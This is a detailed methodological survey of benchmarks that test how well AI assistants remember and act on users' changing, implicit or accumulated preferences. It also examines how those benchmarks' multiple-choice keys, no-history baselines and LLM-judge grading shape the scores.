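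HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 users. Each question has five possible replies, so random guessing would get 20% right. When a user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. Researchers can therefore count how often a model picks the outdated reply, not just how often it is wrong. PersonaMem also bases some wrong replies on outdated information, but its main results don't separate these errors from others.

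The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

These effects are consistent but small, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points between changed and unchanged preferences. Most of the difficulty therefore has nothing to do with change. Part of it comes from the team keeping only questions that five models answered wrongly without the history, which helps explain why ten models scored below chance.

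A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models struggle with the inference itself. For 200 items, the team removed everything except the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. Accuracy fell slightly, from 28.5% with the full history to 27.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 63.5% to 58.0% for Gemini 4. When the team added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4, though GPT-6 Astra still got about half the items wrong.

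This inference seems fair to expect of an assistant, because people can usually make it, at least when they know which preference and which event to compare. For each of 60 sampled items, three people saw the earlier preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose among the five possible preferences. The majority picked the intended one for 86.7% of the items.

But people's preferences usually stay much the same after life events. The team followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after a planned event. Only 17.5% of 470 events moved two to five of those ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that revised its picture of the user after every new job or house move would therefore usually be wrong. The best reply would often be to ask the user, but none of the five options tests whether a model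 does so when it should.

Searching the history doesn't help much either. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the items, slightly less often than a random draw of the same size (22.1%). The news of a promotion, like the remark about jazz, shares few words with the request it affects.

### Preferences that users revise or withdraw

In PersonaMem, the information behind a question has changed 1.2 times on average and never more than three times. *From Recall to Forgetting* gives these figures to motivate Memora, whose users revise and withdraw information much more often. Memora's histories cover a week, a month or a quarter in the lives of ten simulated professionals. By the time a question is asked, the relevant information has been updated or deleted an average of 2.7 times in the weekly version and 14.8 times in the quarterly one. The users hold about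 22 sessions a day, a demanding pace that is probably unrealistic for most people.

Memora uses open-ended scoring. Each question comes with a list of current information that the reply should reflect and a list of outdated information that it should leave out. Three LLM judges vote on each criterion, and they agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. The score for a reply is

max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *A*)),

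where *P* is the share of the current information that the reply reflects, *A* is the share of the outdated information that it avoids, and *λ* is the share of all the criteria that concern outdated information.

Suppose a user once loved Christopher Nolan's films but has grown bored of them, and now asks what to watch. Two criteria cover the user's current tastes and one is to avoid Nolan, so *λ* is 1/3. A reply that meets both current tastes and avoids Nolan scores 100%. A reply that meets both but also recommends a Nolan film scores 1 − 1/3, or 67%. One that meets only one of them and recommends Nolan scores 1/2 − 1/3, or 17%. The penalty is fairly mild, since a user who got the 67% reply might well feel that the assistant hadn't listened.

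Even so, the penalty changes the ranking of memory systems. In the monthly version, MemoryOS and A-Mem reflected more of the current information than Nemori, but they also repeated more outdated information, so Nemori scored higher than both after the penalty.

Outdated information became a bigger problem for memory systems as histories grew. The average penalty across the six systems rose from 18.2 points in the weekly version to 29.5 in the quarterly one, on a scale that adds up three tasks worth 100 points each. For language models working directly from the conversations, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8. This happened because the longer histories no longer fit into the models' input, so old preferences were cut along with much of the information the models needed, and not because the models got better at updating.

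The team also read 25 faulty recommendations from the memory system that did best on that task. In 16 of them, the system had failed to discard an outdated preference. In one case, a reader had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the assistant suggested a historical biography. Another seven were faulty because the system had retrieved only some of the user's preferences.

### Preferences that build up over time

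A preference can also change by becoming more specific. Someone who asks for a quiet hotel may add after one trip that it should be near a station, and after another that breakfast matters more than a gym. All three statements still apply, and an assistant needs all of them to book the right room. *PERMA* tests this with ten simulated users and 808 events. In an "emergence" event, the user first shows a preference in some area of life, and in a "supplement" event, they refine or modify it.

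PERMA tests systems with requests for help at three points: before any relevant event, just after the last relevant event, and at the end of the whole history. The first point shows how well a system does without knowing the user. Comparing the second and third shows how much accuracy it loses as unrelated sessions are added. Every memory system in the study lost accuracy between the second and third points on requests about a single area, such as films or flights.

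Combining preferences from several areas was harder. PERMA includes a test in which a simulated user corrects the assistant until its answer fits. Memory systems and plain retrieval satisfied this user on the first attempt 46% to 55% of the time when the request involved one area, but only 20% to 33% of the time when it involved several. They all used GPT-4o-mini to write the replies, so a stronger model might do better with the same memories.

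*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows ten simulated users for 15 months and tests memory systems at the end of each quarter. The users' histories are records from 16 apps, such as shopping, fitness and messaging apps, rather than conversations with an assistant. Repeated tests can separately measure how well a system retains what is still true and how well it replaces what has changed, which a single score would combine.

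No system was best with both lasting habits and changed preferences. A-Mem remembered lasting habits better than any other system, perhaps because each repetition of a habit added another linked note. Its score on changed preferences fell from 89% at the second checkpoint to 39% at the fifth. The score of HippoRAG2, which stores each new statement alongside the old ones, fell only from 88% to 63%. Xie and colleagues think that A-Mem blurs old and new preferences when it rewrites its notes. The exact percentages are uncertain because the benchmark contains only 383 changes, spread over ten users, four quarters and three kinds of information.

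DynamicMem also compares recounting and acting more directly than PersonaMem does, because both tasks draw on the same stored memory. When Xie and colleagues named a habit and asked for its details, the five systems scored between 52% and 57%. In the other task, the systems were given only a situation, such as a Sunday at 9:15 with coffee just poured, and had to remind the user of the relevant habit, in this case a budget review at 9:30. Scores ranged from 5% to 10%. Some of the gap arises because the first task tells the system which habit to look for, but an assistant that is supposed to offer reminders unprompted would not have that cue.

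## Can a test cover preferences that the user never states outright?

PersonaMem's users tell the assistant when they change their minds, and even in PrefEval's implicit forms the user picks from a list or mentions the preference in passing. Real users often reveal preferences without doing any of these things, as when they ask a chatbot to polish an email that turns down a dinner because the restaurant serves little without meat. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built *PERSONAMEM-V2*, a successor to PersonaMem, around cases like this. They cite OpenAI's finding that most people use chatbots as tools, and infer that most preferences emerge only during everyday tasks.

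### What the histories contain

PersonaMem-v2 has 1,000 simulated users, up from 20 in the first version, and more than 20,000 preferences. GPT-5 turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user asks for help with another task, such as an email, a translation or a social media post. *Know It, Act on It* reuses these conversations and quotes part of one from a user who enjoys kaiseki, a Japanese meal of many seasonal courses. The user never mentions liking it, but writes about cancelling a gathering at a restaurant where the chef had prepared a seasonal sequence of dishes.

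Each user's conversations together make a history of up to 32,000 tokens. A 128,000-token version adds debugging and mathematics sessions unrelated to the user's preferences. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), 953 of the users have complete data at the shorter length. The benchmark has 5,000 test items and another 20,000 for training and validation. Models either answer in their own words or, as in the benchmark's first version, choose among four replies.

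Some of the conversations are traps that contain hypothetical prompts, typed to see what a chatbot can do, or pasted text that somebody else wrote. The assistant should not treat either as a description of the user. Others contain sensitive data, such as a home address, a phone number or an API key (a code that gives software access to an account), which the assistant should not use to personalize anything.

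Users also ask the assistant to forget things. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) counts 4,665 such entries, nearly a fifth of the dataset. *Know It, Act on It* drew 1,000 preferences from PersonaMem-v2 and found that 81.7% came with a request to forget or an update. So to choose the right reply, a model may have to infer a preference from a passing remark and detect that the user later withdrew it.

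### The overall scores

Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models from 2025. They report 37–48% accuracy for frontier models in the abstract but 40–55% for "GPT-5 variants" across multiple-choice and written answers in the results section, and they don't explain the difference. The abstract's other accuracy figures match the multiple-choice results in the body, so 37–48% probably covers multiple choice alone, and the top of the 40–55% range may come from written answers. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on written answers, which fits both ranges. After allowing for guessing, 45.6% corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers.

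Adding a memory module has not changed results much. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven memory systems on the 5,000 multiple-choice items, with GPT-4.1-mini choosing the reply for all seven. Scores range from 38.7% to 53.3%.

### Knowing the person or guessing from the group

PersonaMem-v2 labels many preferences by whether they fit a stereotype of the user's group. The examples below come from *SubtleMemory* (2026) and all belong to one user, who celebrates traditional Nigerian holidays. The scores are averages over all models and both history lengths.

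| Kind of preference | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | Loves spicy jollof rice | 48.9% |
| Neutral | Enjoys science fiction novels | 41.6% |
| Runs against the stereotype | Enjoys Nordic noir detective series | 33.0% |

If models relied only on what each user had revealed, and the clues were equally clear, the three scores should be about the same. A model that guesses from the user's background will score higher on jollof rice and lower on Nordic noir.

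A rough calculation shows that guessing could account for the whole 16-point gap. Suppose that every item is multiple-choice, and that a model correctly answers the same share *k* of each kind from what it has learned about the user and guesses the rest. If guesses about neutral preferences are right 25% of the time, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.416, so *k* is about 22%. The other two scores then require guesses to be right 34% of the time when the preference fits the stereotype and 14% when it goes against it. An assistant could therefore seem better informed just because its users are more typical. Accuracy on preferences that go against the stereotype is a stricter test of what it has learned about the person, since guessing from the stereotype lowers that score.

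The labels depend on GPT-5's idea of a stereotype. GPT-5 wrote a preference for a given persona, then inferred from the preference alone who would be likely to hold it. The team compared that inferred persona with the original. All six tested models also come from OpenAI, so they may share GPT-5's associations more closely than other companies' models would.

Better access to the evidence may reduce a model's reliance on stereotypes. In *Know It, Act on It*, GPT-4o-mini with the full history acted on remembered preferences more often when they fitted the stereotype. When memory systems gave the same model selected information, it acted on them more often when they did not fit.

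Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measure guessing more directly in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 simulated users, 70 of them from PersonaMem-v2, and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. An LLM judge classified every claim about the user. Claims that restated the facts or went one common-sense step beyond them were acceptable, while claims based on a stereotype or on nothing were not. An unsupported claim counted against the model even if it was true.

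Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of claims lacked support. The tasks explain part of this, because nobody can describe a person's apartment from three facts about their job and hobbies without making something up. But all 12 models made more unsupported claims about stereotypical users (44.8% on average) than about users who defied the stereotype (37.0%). Models seem to guess from a user's group more readily when the few facts they have fit the stereotype.

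### Whose preference is it?

In PersonaMem-v2, models scored lowest when they had to tell another person's preferences from the user's. They averaged 17.5% on this task, compared with 42.1% on users' own preferences. Scores on the task varied by 11.7 points either way, but an average of 17.5% would be worse than guessing on multiple-choice items.

A score below chance suggests that models often detect the preference but attribute it to the wrong person. Everyday tasks let an assistant learn about people indirectly, but they also make it harder to tell which people it is learning about. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a friend's message, in which the friend explains that she is vegan. An assistant that later offers the user only vegan recipes has read and remembered the message correctly, but has mistaken the friend's diet for the user's. It could easily make the same mistake with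 the email about dinner, which might be the user's own or one that the user is polishing for a colleague.

### Is the difficulty recall or reasoning?

Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 brought no significant gain in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reasoning, rather than the ability to handle long histories, is the main bottleneck. They note that the leading models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, are strong reasoners. Reasoning models had no advantage on the first PersonaMem, where users state most of the relevant information.

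The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that unrelated text did little harm. The 96,000 tokens that the team removed were debugging and mathematics, which a model is unlikely to mistake for evidence about someone's diet. The model still had to find the relevant conversation among dozens with the same user.

Retrieval results further support the conclusion. Bao and colleagues' own system searches the raw history and sends the best passages to GPT-4.1-mini. With the same search components, it scored 89.9% on LongMemEval, where the conversations state the answers literally, and 49.6% on PersonaMem-v2. Search failures could still explain some of that gap, since a request for a holiday plan may not resemble an email about dinner.

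*Know It, Act on It* separates the two causes. It examines 168 cases, all based on PersonaMem-v2's original conversations, in which a memory system called Mem0 could name a preference when asked but didn't act on it. Giving the model the original conversation fixed only 11% of the cases. Stating the preference in a sentence fixed another 70%, and the remaining 19% failed even then. In most cases, then, the model had the right passage but didn't work out what it implied. The model was GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models may do better.

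Even so, "reasoning" may be the wrong name for the problem. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, found that models did worse as users expressed preferences less directly, from plain statements to experiences described over several sessions. *Know It, Act on It* complicates that ordering. It presents the same 1,000 preferences in three ways and then asks about them directly, with questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" Claude 4.6 Sonnet answered 99.3% correctly when the user had stated the preference. Its accuracy was 80.4% when the user never stated the preference but the whole conversation was about the subject, as when someone with watery eyes asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy. It was 49.0% with PersonaMem-v2's conversations, where the clue is a side detail in another task.

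Models seem to have more trouble noticing that a side detail reveals something about the user than inferring the preference from it. If inference were the only difficulty, the request for tablets should be hard too. A model can miss the detail's relevance even when the email is in its input, so a longer input limit wouldn't help.

### Who says the answer key is right?

The scores may also be low because some conversations don't establish the preference at all. When a user says "I don't like jazz", anyone can check the answer key against the transcript. In PersonaMem-v2, GPT-5 chose the preference first and then wrote a conversation meant to reveal it. The preference is true of the simulated user by definition, but the test is fair only if a careful reader could work it out from the conversation.

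In Jiang and colleagues' validation, several GPT-5 judges vote at each stage, and only about 30% of the items survive. The judges check that the keyed reply reflects the recorded preference, that no other reply does, and that a model can't find the answer without the history. None of the published criteria requires the conversation to contain enough evidence for the preference. The team used GPT-5 for all generation and validation, whereas three volunteers had checked a sample of the first PersonaMem. The judges may also interpret a vague clue as intended because the same model wrote it.

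One excerpt in *Know It, Act on It* shows the risk that a user's words don't clearly imply the recorded preference. The preference is a pollen allergy, and the user writes of lingering in the house and taking a pipe outside only in the cooler evening hours. Hot weather would explain this behaviour just as well, though the excerpt is abbreviated and the full conversation may contain a better clue.

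The same pattern holds for health preferences as a group. Claude 4.6 Sonnet could name 21.6% of them from PersonaMem-v2's original conversations but 72.2% from versions rewritten under instructions that a perceptive reader should be able to infer the core of the preference. Some of its failures on the original conversations may therefore be reasonable caution that the benchmark counts as error. The clues do carry some information, since a small model that Jiang and colleagues trained on other users' data reached 53.8% on multiple choice. However, part of what that model learned may be the sort of reply GPT-5 tends to mark as correct.

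People could settle much of this by reading the conversations without seeing the answer key. In a similar check on *HorizonBench*, the majority of the three readers usually chose the preference in the key, but all three chose it for only 70% of the items, so readers can disagree even when the evidence is good. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), two annotators judged that 99.3% of 112 sessions conveyed the intended preference, but that is an easier standard because a clue looks more obvious to someone checking for a particular answer.

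The same reply can be judged right or wrong depending on the standard. An assistant that treated the pipe smoker as allergic to pollen would match PersonaMem-v2's answer key, but the assumption would probably count as a fabrication under Sun and colleagues' rules. Asking the user about allergies before planning a picnic would be sensible under either standard.

*PersonaMem-v3* is more cautious about inferring preferences than PersonaMem-v2, which typically relies on one short conversation. It starts from records of real social media use, where skipping a post may mean that the user disliked it or was busy, so a single skip never establishes a preference. Each supporting action counts for one point if it is explicit, such as a like, and half a point if it is implicit, such as lingering on a post. A lasting preference needs 20 points when the evidence is explicit and 50 points (about 100 actions)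 when it is implicit.

Repetition makes an accidental reading less likely, but a model still interprets the actions. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) calls this ambiguity irreducible without an independent record of what the signals meant. The user is the obvious source of such a record, but *PersonaMem-v3* has no single real person to ask, because its source data creates each user by mixing the histories of about ten people to protect privacy.

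## What does a multiple-choice score measure?

Multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key, without a human or model judge. Jiang and colleagues have three copies of GPT-5-Chat grade every written answer, so scoring one model on the 5,000 PersonaMem-v2 items takes 15,000 judge calls. An exact key also helps in training. The same team made 80% of its small model's training questions multiple-choice to keep the reward signal stable.

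The multiple-choice format assumes that exactly one reply is right and that somebody has already written it. The only human test of the first assumption covered 90 items from the original PersonaMem. By majority vote, three volunteers judged the reply marked as correct to be the best in 90.0% of items. Their agreement on whether it was the best was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 on whether it was correct at all. So for some items, at least one volunteer thought another reply was at least as good.

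The 90% figure may be too high, since the volunteers could see which reply was marked correct. Jiang and colleagues did not ask them to take the test, because reading the full histories would have taken too long, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. Still, doubt about the correct answer to one item in ten can't explain why the best models scored only 52%.

The second assumption rules out some good replies. An assistant that would have asked the user a question, or suggested a fifth restaurant, has to pick one of the four options. *Evoking User Memory* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt for PersonaMem that tells the model to make its best guess if it doesn't know.

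### Allowing for lucky guesses

The usual correction for guessing is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Random guessing among four options would average 25%, so PersonaMem's top score of 52%, corrected for guessing, becomes (0.52 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 36%. HorizonBench has five options, so its top score of 52.8% becomes 41%. The number of options can differ even within one paper. *ElasticMem* (2026) uses four options for PersonaMem and ten for LoCoMo and LongMemEval, so a raw score of 50% would become 33% on PersonaMem and 44% on the other two.

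A corrected score of 36% means that the model knew 36% of the answers only if it picked evenly among the four options on the rest. Models often know part of an answer. A model that could always rule out two wrong options, but had to guess between the other two, would score 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, the same as for a model that knew a third of the answers and nothing about the rest. A score below chance becomes negative, which can't be a share of answers known and shows that the model wasn't picking evenly.

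### What the wrong options test

The difficulty of an item depends on its distractors as much as on its history. Suppose the pizza lover with the gluten allergy, who has also just bought a car, asks for dinner ideas. The marked reply is pizza on a gluten-free base. Here are some possible distractors:

| Distractor | Example | What the model needs in order to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | "Get your usual pizza from the place on the corner." | The order of events: the allergy came after the liking |
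| Irrelevant | "Take the new car out and find somewhere with a view." | A sense of which facts matter for this request |
| Generic | "Roast a chicken with some vegetables." | Knowledge that another reply fits this user better |
| Unsupported | "Make that risotto you loved last week." | Confidence that the user never mentioned a risotto |

An item with three outdated distractors tests whether the model uses the user's most recent information. If all three are generic, the model may not need the history, because the only reply that sounds personal is probably the right one. The generic reply also isn't really wrong, since the user could happily eat the chicken it suggests. The item therefore tests whether the model chooses a personal answer over one that is merely suitable.

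Jiang and colleagues describe PersonaMem's distractors as outdated or irrelevant in one place, and as overlooking or contradicting the persona in another. In PersonaMem-v2, all four replies are reasonable but only one is personalized to the user, which is closer to the roast chicken example. *CUE-Mem* (2026), which includes images, uses distractors that are too generic, conflict with what the user has revealed, or lack support in the history. To catch a model that always picks the most personal-sounding reply, it also has items where the right option is to say that the history doesn't contain enough evidence.

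Researchers can also adapt their prompts to the distractors. The PersonaMem prompt in *Beyond Memory Construction* tells the model to penalize options that conflict with later updates or add unsupported details, and not to prefer advice that is "generic but plausible". These instructions come close to listing the distractor types. Real users don't give such instructions, so a score obtained with this prompt may overstate how well the system would do in ordinary use.

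### Scores without any history

If a model can pick the right reply without seeing the history, the item doesn't test memory. Both PersonaMem papers therefore used a blind filter, which drops items that a model answers correctly from the question and options alone.

Other researchers have since tested models on both benchmarks without the history, and the filters seem to have worked only in part. On the original PersonaMem, Zhang and colleagues found that a model without the history scored 38.5% on the items with 32,000-token histories, 31.2% on those with 128,000 tokens and 27.3% on those with a million. The last figure is close to what guessing would give, but it averages very uneven results. The model scored about 60% on questions about the reasons for a change and about how a preference evolved, and about 18% on three other types of question.

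*TransMem* (2026) shows this most clearly because it reports scores for the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the history. The last column applies the correction for guessing, using the model's own no-history score instead of the 25%.

| Type of question (32,000 tokens) | Items | No history | Full history | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisit the reasons | 54 | 67% | 91% | 72% |
| Track the full evolution | 100 | 57% | 77% | 47% |
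| Recommend in line with preferences | 54 | 43% | 61% | 32% |
| Recall shared facts | 113 | 36% | 69% | 51% |
| Generalize to new scenarios | 49 | 27% | 78% | 69% |
| Acknowledge the latest preference | 17 | 24% | 59% | 46% |
| Suggest new ideas | 88 | 8% | 27% | 21% |

With full history, the model's raw scores were 91% for recalling reasons and 78% for applying a preference in a new situation, but after the correction the two are about equal. This casts doubt on one of the main findings from 2025, that models were good at recounting why a preference had changed but poor at acting on the change. The 15 models in that study averaged 72% on questions about reasons with the 128,000-token histories. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 68% on the same type of question without any history. Because the models differ, the two figures don't show how much the history helped, but the questions and options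 alone may account for much of the 2025 average.

Some questions gave away the answer. *TransMem* used GPT-4o to find items whose question contained the key information, and removed 114 of 589 at the shorter length and 285 of 2,446 at the longer one. Questions about reasons were the worst affected, with 45 of 99 removed at the shorter length. The table shows scores after this removal, so the 67% score without history on the remaining 54 must have another cause. The audit prompt instructed GPT-4o to keep items answerable by general common sense, which may explain much of that score.

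A blind filter can leave in items that a model can answer without the history. The filtering model may get an easy item wrong by chance, especially if it has only one attempt. A stronger model may also pick up on cues that the filtering model missed. In *TransMem*, the larger of two Qwen models scored higher than the smaller one without the history at both lengths, 38% to 35% and 40% to 33%.

Models differ even more on PersonaMem-v2, where GPT-5 did the filtering. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, tested two recent models:

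| Model | No history | Full history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.6% | 56.9% | 12.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.6% | 52.7% | 26.1 points |

The filter worked well against DeepSeek but not against Qwen, which scored nearly as high without the history as GPT-5-Chat did with it in 2025 (45.6%). The history raised DeepSeek's score twice as much as Qwen's, even though Qwen looks better at personalization when only the full-history scores are compared.

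On PersonaMem-v2 items set in conversations about general knowledge, Qwen scored 51.9% with the history and 64.4% without it. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the extra text interfered with questions the model could otherwise answer. But Qwen could hardly have known the users' preferences without the history, so it must have answered many of these items correctly from the wording of the questions and options or from general expectations about people.

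HorizonBench's stricter filter, which uses five models, doesn't restore the 25% baseline either, because it pushes the no-history score below chance. A model's own no-history score is therefore a better baseline than 25%, and it takes little compute to measure because the inputs are short. The problem is much smaller when models have to write the answer. On the lookup questions in *Know It, Act on It*, all four models scored below 3% without history.

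### Why models scored below chance

On PersonaMem's requests for new ideas, the 15 models averaged 18% with the 128,000-token histories, and 12 of them scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The four models tested on the million-token version averaged 13%. The 128,000-token version has roughly 500 of these items, so guessing would nearly always score within about four points of 25%. Something in the items therefore led models away from the reply marked correct.

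It is less clear what drew the models to the wrong replies, but those replies must have looked better even to a model that hadn't seen the history. At 32,000 tokens, the no-history scores were lower still, between 8% and 12% for three models. A wrong reply that names something the user already enjoys can look well personalized, even though the user has asked for something new. That can't explain the no-history scores, because a model needs the history to recognize the user's old favourites.

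The blind filter may have contributed. It removes items that a model answers correctly without the history, which leaves a larger share of items where such a model would choose a wrong reply. But the filter was also applied to questions about reasons, and models without the history score far above chance on those, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues print one of these items. The user asks for new evidence-based practices to explore in healthcare decisions, and the options are patient-centred communication, artificial intelligence for predictive analytics, systematic reviews of clinical trials, and shared decision-making. The answer marked correct is systematic reviews of clinical trials. Someone who didn't know the user might well choose artificial intelligence because it sounds newest. If many items are like this one, the word "new" could be leading models to choose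 the wrong answer, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Newer models can overcome the pull. Qwen3.5-27B scored 50% on new ideas at 32,000 tokens when the memory system A-Mem chose what to show it, compared with 8% without any history. So the low scores of 2025 don't mean that the items are impossible or that most of their answer keys are wrong.

### The order and length of the options

Language models sometimes favour an option because of its position or its letter. PersonaMem puts the four replies in random order, so a model that always answered (a) would score about 25%, the same as guessing. But a model that knew the right reply and still chose another out of habit would lose points for a reason unrelated to memory.

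Bao and colleagues keep the order and the letters fixed across the runs they compare, so a lucky shuffle can't favour one memory system over another. This doesn't show how much the layout matters. To find out, a tester could run each item four times, with the right reply in each position once, and count only the items that the model gets right every time. Someone guessing at random would pass 1 item in 256.

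Reply length can also reveal the correct answer. A reply that refers to the user's circumstances may be longer than a generic one, and a model could learn to pick the longest. Jiang and colleagues report no test of option order or reply length for the original PersonaMem. A program that always chooses the longest reply could check for a length cue without using a model. If it scored well above 25%, the no-history results would be easier to explain.

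### Scoring by probability

The options reveal what an item is about, so Jiang and colleagues also tried a second method on the 32,000-token histories. They gave the model only the history and the request, then calculated how likely it would be to write each option as its reply.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a reply *r* made of *T* tokens *x*₁ to *x*_T, following a history *C* and a request *q*, the score is

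score(*r*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *C*, *q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the reply. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Take a short reply, "Try Luigi's pizza", and a longer one, "Ask for their gluten-free pizza base", and treat each word as one token. Suppose the model gives the three words of the first reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and each of the six words of the second a probability of 0.6. (The logarithms below are natural ones.)

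- The short reply has a total probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. Its logarithm is −2.30, and dividing by 3 gives −0.77.
- The long reply has a total probability of 0.6⁶ = 0.047. Its logarithm is −3.07, and dividing by 6 gives −0.51.

The short reply would score highest by total probability, mainly because it has fewer words. Dividing by length corrects for this, and the gluten-free reply then scores highest.

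The correction creates a new weakness, because padding a reply with predictable words can raise its score. If the short reply ended with four more words, each with a probability of 0.9, its score would rise to −2.72/7, or −0.39. The reply suggesting ordinary pizza would then win, although its advice hadn't changed.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 46% by this method and 41% when it chose from the list. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to personalize a reply without seeing the options. The evidence is thin, because they compared the two methods on only one model, and a gap of five points on about 590 items could be partly chance. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also scored 46%, so the method may miss some of what a stronger model can do. The method also can't be used with most commercial models, because their makers don't release the probabilities it requires.

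Hiding the options brings the test closer to real use, but the model still doesn't write a reply. The score shows only which of four replies, all drafted by GPT-4o, the model rates most likely. A model might rank the gluten-free reply above the other three and still recommend Luigi's when writing its own reply.

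## What goes wrong when written answers are graded?

When a model writes its own reply, no answer key can list every reply that would suit the user. If the pizza lover with the gluten allergy asks what to have for dinner, hundreds of dishes would do, so the grader has to judge each reply on its merits. Checking whether the reply mentions the allergy is a poor way to do this. "Grilled fish with rice" is safe, but the assistant may have remembered the allergy or picked a safe dish by chance. "With your gluten allergy in mind, how about a sourdough pizza?" shows that the assistant remembered, but the pizza could still make the user ill.

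People seem to give a reply little credit just for mentioning a detail about the user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had three people and five language models compare generic replies with personalized ones on a five-point scale. Explicit mentions of such details in the personalized replies changed the people's average rating by only 0.03 points. Several open-weight models (which anyone can download) rated replies with these mentions higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. The models that mentioned users' details most often in their own replies also tended to raise their ratings most for mentions when judging. Five models are too few to prove much, but an assistant's score may depend partly on whether it and its judge both tend to mention users' details.

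### From one question to a panel of judges

In the simplest design, the judge answers a single question. For LongMemEval's preference items, *Memory Tax* (2026) gives the judge a description of the desired reply and passes any answer that "recalls and utilizes user's personal information correctly". An answer like fish with rice is hard to grade this way, since nothing in it shows that the assistant recalled anything. PrefEval avoids the problem with four checks, which separate whether an answer violates the user's preference from whether it mentions that preference.

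Grading is easier for a judge when the test breaks a task into small pass/fail criteria. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a simulated iPhone. When a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", separate criteria cover whether the agent made a booking and whether it chose the right restaurant, time and party size. The judge receives the user's profile and any details that the agent could learn only by asking, so it mostly compares one value with another. There is no such list of correct values for dinner ideas or travel plans.

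Rubrics replace pass and fail with a scale. RealPref, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues built, scores each reply from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. A scale can separate an excellent plan from a passable one, but the judge has to decide what distinguishes a 3 from a 4. The awareness scale is also based on the assumption that a model aware of a preference will mention it. A reply that neither mentions nor reflects the preference gets 1, and every higher score requires a mention. A reply that suggests fish with rice to suit the user's allergy, without mentioning the allergy, could therefore score 4 for alignment and 1 for awareness, or fit nowhere on the awareness scale.

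Several judges can also vote, as they do in Memora and PersonaMem-v2. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes from the same model mostly repeat the same mistakes. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, depending on the model. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. At a correlation of 0.7, the paper's formula puts that figure at only 80.5%. PersonaMem-v2 uses three copies of GPT-5-Chat, so it may not gain much from voting. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

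### What agreement with people establishes

Most benchmarks support their judge by having people grade a sample of the same replies. These are typical results:

| Source | What people graded | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (PrefEval) | 200 verdicts | 95% |
| Guo and colleagues (RealPref) | 100 replies, scored 1 to 5 | Correlation of 0.88 |
| Ning and colleagues (iPrefBench) | Pass/fail criteria for 100 task attempts | 95.7%, kappa 0.89 |
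| *Know It, Act on It* | 100 verdicts on recalling a preference, 100 on acting on it | Kappa 0.91 and 0.84 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Adjusting for chance matters because a useless judge can have high raw agreement. Suppose that 90 of 100 replies break the user's preference. A judge that failed every reply would agree with a careful person 90% of the time, yet it would never recognise a good reply. Its kappa would be zero. In iPrefBench, chance alone would produce agreement of about 60%, so 95.7% is well above chance. PrefEval's 5% error rate is harder to interpret because it has no such adjustment, and most models failed most of its items when they had no help. The sample is also small, and ten errors in 200 verdicts are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to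 9%.

Correlation has a different weakness in that it ignores a judge's overall leniency. A judge that scored every reply one point too high could still correlate perfectly with human ratings. The judge in RealPref doesn't seem to have been too lenient, since it and people used the scale in similar ways. The judge in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which contains 2,830 pairs of a good and a bad personalized reply, was somewhat too lenient. It preferred the same reply as the human raters in 97.5% of pairs, but on a scale from 0 to 1, it gave the bad replies an average of 0.39, while people gave them 0.12.

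Many validation studies add a second model as a judge. In RealPref, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2,000 replies, and its scores correlated at 0.86 with those of the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4. In iPrefBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 95.9% of the criteria. This check is especially useful because Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the seven agents it graded. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistake, so a second model can't replace human graders.

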